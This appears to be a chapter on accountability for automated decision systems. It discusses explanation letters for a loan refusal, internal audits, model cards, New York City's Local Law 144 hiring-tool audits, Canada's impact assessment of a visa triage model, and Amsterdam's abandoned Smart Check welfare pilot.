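> We have refused your application. A computer program made this decision without any involvement by our staff. It gave you 50 points, and we lend only to people with at least 80. The program used two facts, your income and your debts. Everyone starts with 30 points, and you gained 20 because your application form shows an income of €48,000 a year, and we count anything above €40,000 as high. You gained none for your debts because the enclosed report from a credit data supplier, which lists each debt, shows a total of €21,000, and we count anything above €10,000 as high. With debts of €10,000 or less, you would have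 had 90 points and we would have approved you, provided your income stayed above €40,000. If any of the debts are not yours, you can tell us and we will recalculate your score. You can also ask a member of staff to review the decision, tell us about anything we have overlooked, or contest the refusal.

Both letters are accurate. The first is shorter and names the right factor, and a lender could produce it automatically for any model. But the rival lender could send the same letter. In its version of the second letter, the rival would have to admit that paying off her debts would earn her only 65 points, and that it would have approved her if she had been poorer as well. She would have good reason to question such a rule, and the lender might rather change it than put it in writing.

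The second letter also makes a false record much easier to detect. She learns from the first letter that the lender considers her debt high, which she might attribute to her credit card. The second letter shows the amount, where the lender got it, and a list of debts that includes the stranger's. Proof that those debts are not hers should lead the lender to reverse its decision.

The first letter probably fails the Court of Justice's standard. It names two kinds of data but does not describe how the lender used them or what would have changed the result, so she could hardly use it to contest the refusal. The German judges would presumably object to it for much the same reason they objected to SCHUFA's marks. The second letter seems likely to pass, although no court has ruled on one like it.

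It still doesn't give her a reason why debt should matter so much, which Górski would insist on, or evidence that people with 50 points often default. She also has to trust that the program works as the lender describes. An ombudsman could check this by running the program on her application with the debt changed to a low figure.

The lender may object that the second letter reveals its whole formula. It could omit the points and keep the rest, since she most needs the two facts, their limits and the effect of lower debt. If it thought even this revealed a trade secret, it would have to submit the information to the authority or the court and let them decide.

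A lender whose model uses a thousand inputs has a harder task. It could name the data that mattered most, report a few counterfactuals that it has checked by rerunning the model, and state the range within which each one holds, as on an Explanation Card. For some models, that range will be so narrow, or the exceptions so numerous, that a short letter could not be both accurate and informative. The Court of Justice does not accept complexity as an excuse, so such a lender may have to choose a simpler model that it can explain in a letter.

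## Audits, impact assessments and documentation in use

The European rights to an explanation take effect only after a decision and help one person at a time. Companies and public bodies can also examine a whole system, often before it makes any decisions. An audit checks the system against a standard, an impact assessment estimates what harm it could do, and standard documents record how developers built it. Each of these instruments combines a norm with technical evidence, but they differ in who judges the evidence and what happens if it reveals a problem.

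| Instrument | Norm | Technical evidence | Who judges it | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company's own principles | Tests before launch | The company's auditors and managers | Repairs, delay or cancellation, if managers agree |
| Model cards and datasheets | Developers should document models and data | Performance for different groups, origin of the data | Whoever reads them | Nothing automatic |
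| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers must have hiring tools audited every year and publish the results | Selection rates by race and sex | Job applicants and the public | Nothing under this law, though the figures may help someone sue |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Departments must assess a system before using it | Questionnaire, bias tests, expert review | Mostly the department itself | More safeguards |
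| Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot | The city's own conditions for fair fraud checks | Bias tests and a trial on real applications | City officials and politicians | The city can drop the system |

### An internal audit, stage by stage

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) describes an audit that a company's own staff carry out before launching a system. Outside auditors usually start after the system has begun to affect people, and can often only send it inputs and look at the outputs. Employees can see the training data and earlier versions, and they can still stop the launch.

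The audit has five stages. Suppose the lender with the two-fact scoring rule ran one before taking its first application.

1. Scoping. The auditors ask what the system is for, whom it could harm and which company principles apply. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, with help from independent experts and people from the groups most at risk.
2. Mapping. They find out who is responsible for each part of the system and interview them. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which a team lists what could go wrong. One entry on the lender's list should be a debt recorded against the wrong person.
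3. Artifact collection. They work through a checklist of documents that the developers should have produced, and can demand any that are missing. Here they would learn that the data supplier matches debts to people by name and date of birth alone.
4. Testing. They try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed, for example by submitting applications from people who share a name and a birthday. They then rate each risk as high, medium or low according to how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do.
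5. Reflection. They compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a repair plan with the engineers, such as checking addresses too. Managers use the plan to decide about the launch. The documents go into a design history file, modelled on the files that makers of medical devices must keep, so that somebody can later reconstruct who decided what.

Raji and colleagues apply the method to two imaginary projects. A smile detector for photo booths works less well for some groups, and the company can launch it after training it on more varied faces and asking customers for permission. A tool for screening reports of child abuse is much harder to approve, because a false alarm may separate a family and a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. They suggest the company might delay or cancel the tool.

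Imaginary clients illustrate an audit well, but they can't show whether real managers would cancel a profitable product. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, concede that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and that an audit can turn into reputation management. They also don't specify how close a system's results for different groups must be. Engineers will want a numerical threshold, and without one, auditors and managers can interpret the same test result differently.

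Two documents supply much of what the auditors collect at the third stage. A datasheet describes a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues took the idea from the sheets that come with electronic components, and theirs covers how people gathered the data, whether anyone reviewed the ethics of doing so, and what the data is suitable for. A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed, describes a trained model, including its intended use, the assumptions behind it, the data used to test it and its performance for different groups. (An Explanation Card is narrower, since it states how far a single explanation can be relied on.)

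The lender's datasheet would record the crude matching of debts, and its model card might state that nobody had tested the model on people with irregular wages. Either disclosure would help an ombudsman later, because the lender could no longer claim the problem was unforeseeable. But neither document obliges anyone to act on what it discloses. Cooper and colleagues classify frameworks of this kind as standards of care, which do not guarantee accountability by themselves.

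### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision software. It covers tools that score, rank or recommend candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer in the city may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for differences by race and sex within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

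The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, the selection rates are 50% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

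For tools that give scores, the audit instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues object in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, giving a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.05/0.15, or about 0.33. Filippi and colleagues worked at Holistic AI, a firm that conducts these audits and would have to use the measure they criticised. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), another group of auditors considered the calculation too narrow on its own and added checks of governance and risk.

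#### How many employers posted an audit

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the audits in autumn 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, which depends on how much weight they give to the score. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that lets the score outweigh every other criterion would need an audit. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may be ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that fail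 to. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The law also gives employers a reason not to publish their audit results. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at no more than $547,500 a year. An employer that expects a 1% chance of the maximum fine would lose, on average, about $5,500 a year by posting nothing. Posting a ratio of 0.6 could give rejected candidates evidence for a much more expensive lawsuit. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

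The law changed some behaviour. One company replied that it has stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still uses them elsewhere. Candidates for those jobs might avoid a biased tool as a result, or they might be assessed by recruiters whose bias nobody measures.

#### What was in the audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116, published in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386. The two results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one puts the audit in the 53%. The later collection is also larger.

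Many ratios mean less than they seem to, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some candidates. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If some candidates' sex is unknown, the true selection rate for women lies between two extremes:

selected / (applied + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applied + unknown)

Suppose the tool selects 50% of men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, and another 30 candidates did not state their sex. If all 30 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 40/130 and the ratio about 0.62. If all 30 were women whom it selected, the rate would be 70/130 and the ratio about 1.08. In the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this case is unlikely, and the figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown candidates resembled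 the known ones.

Some audits contained no information about the tool. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too little data of its own, and at least one auditor produced the candidates' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will average about the same for every group, whatever the tool does. Other audits pooled data from several employers, so readers could not tell how the tool had affected candidates at the company that posted the result. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

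#### What the enforcing agency did

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. A rejected candidate rarely knows that a tool was involved, so complaints are a poor way to find violations. As of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks. The department had checked 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. This is better evidence of failure than the students' search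 because it compares two official reviews of the same employers.

The department has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. However, law firms have an interest in alarming their clients, and most of the activity WilmerHale describes concerns prices and subscriptions.

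Self-reporting is a weakness inside the city government too. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a separate state audit, in which auditors noted that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect employees.

### Canada's directive and the visa queue

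Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and avoids New York's problem of employers quietly exempting themselves. Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with weighted answers whose total places the system at one of four impact levels. The original 2019 version of the directive, since amended, tied a department's duties to these levels.

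| Level | Expected effects | Explanation to the person | Must a human make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Brief and reversible | General information on common results | No |
| II | Short-term and probably reversible | On request, after a refusal | No |
| III | Lasting and hard to reverse | With every refusal | Yes |
| IV | Permanent and irreversible | With every refusal | Yes |

A department's duty to explain grows with the harm it expects its own system to do, so underestimating that harm also reduces its duties.

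*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines how this worked for a system that sorts temporary visa applications. The immigration department uses the system to separate simple applications from complex ones and to approve the eligibility of some simple ones automatically. An officer still checks whether each of those applicants may enter the country, and only officers can refuse anyone. The department's assessment put the system at Level II.

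An outside expert review is compulsory at that level, and it had some influence. The reviewers, from Canada's National Research Council, praised the transparency of the model, a decision tree, but also recommended trying more complex models, including neural networks. The department kept the decision tree because the alternatives would have been harder to explain. A norm of explainability therefore affected the technical design, as Rudin would hope.

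Applicants gained little from this. Das and colleagues collected about 3,200 posts from five discussion groups on Reddit and studied the roughly 5% that were about temporary visas. People compared bank balances and travel histories to guess what the officers wanted. One wrote about a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and had declared C$1,500 for the stay. The refusal letter said that the friend's "assets and financial situation are insufficient" but did not say how much money would have been enough.

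Describing the decision tree would not have answered that question, because an officer had made the decision. The department does not tell officers which rules the model used, to avoid swaying them, so they can't explain the model's part to an applicant. The model itself affects how long applicants wait. Simple applications move faster, and the rest stay in the queue, where, by one applicant's account, official waiting times had risen from around 210 days to more than 390. Failing to get a quick approval is not a refusal, so the duty to explain refusals does not seem to cover it.

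The questionnaire also makes it easy to give thin answers, because only nine of its 65 questions about risk require a written explanation. The department rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", but one person on Reddit had a time-sensitive job offer and another, who was pregnant, wanted her parents to come and support her. The department reported testing for bias, mainly by gender, but did not publish many of the supporting documents. Nationality, which applicants worried about most, got much less attention.

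The Reddit posts are weak evidence about the model, because people who are refused or kept waiting are probably more likely to post, and nobody can tell which of their applications the model delayed. The posts are better evidence about the explanations, since applicants who had received a useful explanation would have had less reason to ask strangers how much money to show.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

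Amsterdam tested a model called Smart Check on real welfare applications and then abandoned it. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes the project and is a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The model was meant to select applications to investigate for errors or fraud. The city hoped it would select fewer people than caseworkers did and be right about them more often.

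The city followed much of researchers' advice. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable model from the same family as the GA2M in the pneumonia study. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. The developers left out sex, age and nationality, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

Although the model did not use nationality, it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants when the developers tested it on past cases. The model was trained on earlier investigations, so it could reproduce any prejudice in the caseworkers' choices through facts that correlated with nationality. The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less. This largely removed the difference on past data.

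The city consulted its Participation Council, a body of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the whole project because its members did not want the city to treat people who ask for help as suspects. A better bias test could not have met that objection. The city went ahead with a pilot anyway.

The pilot ran on new applications for about three months in 2023. Smart Check flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. It was also biased again, but now Dutch applicants and women were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The alderman responsible for welfare ended the project that November.

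As its supporters promise, the technical work found a bias that nobody had intended, and the pilot then showed that the repair did not work for new applicants. An explanation of the model would not have revealed this, because the readable charts show how the model adds up its 15 facts, while the failure came from how those facts were distributed among applicants. The normative side supplied the conditions that the model had to meet and an elected politician who could stop it. The council's objection did not stop the pilot, though it may have made a disappointing result harder to defend.

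Neither side settled what fair treatment would have been. The developers focused on people who were wrongly flagged, but fairness can be measured in other ways, and the measures can conflict. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 20 applications from the first group and 10 from the second contain errors. A model flags half of the applications with errors and 10% of those without.

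| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 10 | 5 |
| Wrongly flagged | 8 | 9 |
| Chance that an application without errors gets flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 56% | 36% |

The model wrongly flags the same share of innocent applicants in both groups, but a flag on someone in the second group is much more likely to be wrong. Testing cannot determine which of these matters more, so someone has to decide. Ending the pilot did not resolve the council's objection either, because caseworkers went back to choosing which applications to investigate, with whatever biases the model had learned from.

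### Paperwork or missing powers

Critics expect audits and assessments to become paperwork that staff learn to complete and organisations display as proof of ethical conduct. This resembles ethics bluewashing, except that a law now requires the display. The audits based on random numbers are very strong evidence for the critics' view, and the many yes/no answers in Canada's questionnaire also give it some support.

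Defenders reply that the instruments fail because nobody has the access or the power to make them work. They too can point to New York's law. When Wright and colleagues studied it, the law gave the department no power to search for violations on its own initiative and gave candidates no right to sue over a missing audit. It also created no central register, so researchers took more than a year to find the audits.

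New York may now provide a test of the two views. If the defenders are right, tougher enforcement should lead to more audits that use employers' own data. If the critics are right, it will lead to more audits that contain as little as before. Researchers could not distinguish these outcomes just by counting the posted audits, as the students did. They would also have to repeat the analysis by Gerchick and colleagues.

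Access and sanctions would probably not be enough, however. A fine for not posting an audit gives an employer a reason to post one, but under the present rules that audit could still use test data and report any impact ratio. Sanctions affect the quality of an audit only if the law also states which data is acceptable and which results are not. In Canada, the reviewers had access to information about the model, but their task was to judge the modelling, and nobody in the process had to ask on an applicant's behalf how much money a four-hour layover requires.

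Amsterdam is also a difficult case for the defenders, because no regulator threatened the city with a penalty. The pilot's results went to someone who could end the project and had said beforehand what it was supposed to achieve. Officials could compare the model with caseworkers on the same kind of applications, so they did not have to argue in the abstract about whether an error rate was high. They also did not yet depend on the model, so stopping it was fairly easy. The New York employers, by contrast, had already bought their tools, decided for themselves whether the law applied to them, and were the only ones who would suffer if a published ratio was bad.

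Three cases are too few to establish which of these features matters most. Amsterdam's politicians were also unusually sensitive to the risks, because the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud a few years earlier. A private lender has no similar history and does not answer to voters, so a regulator would have to impose what Amsterdam did voluntarily. The regulator could require a trial on real applications, set the acceptable rate of mistaken refusals before the trial starts, and keep the power to forbid the launch.
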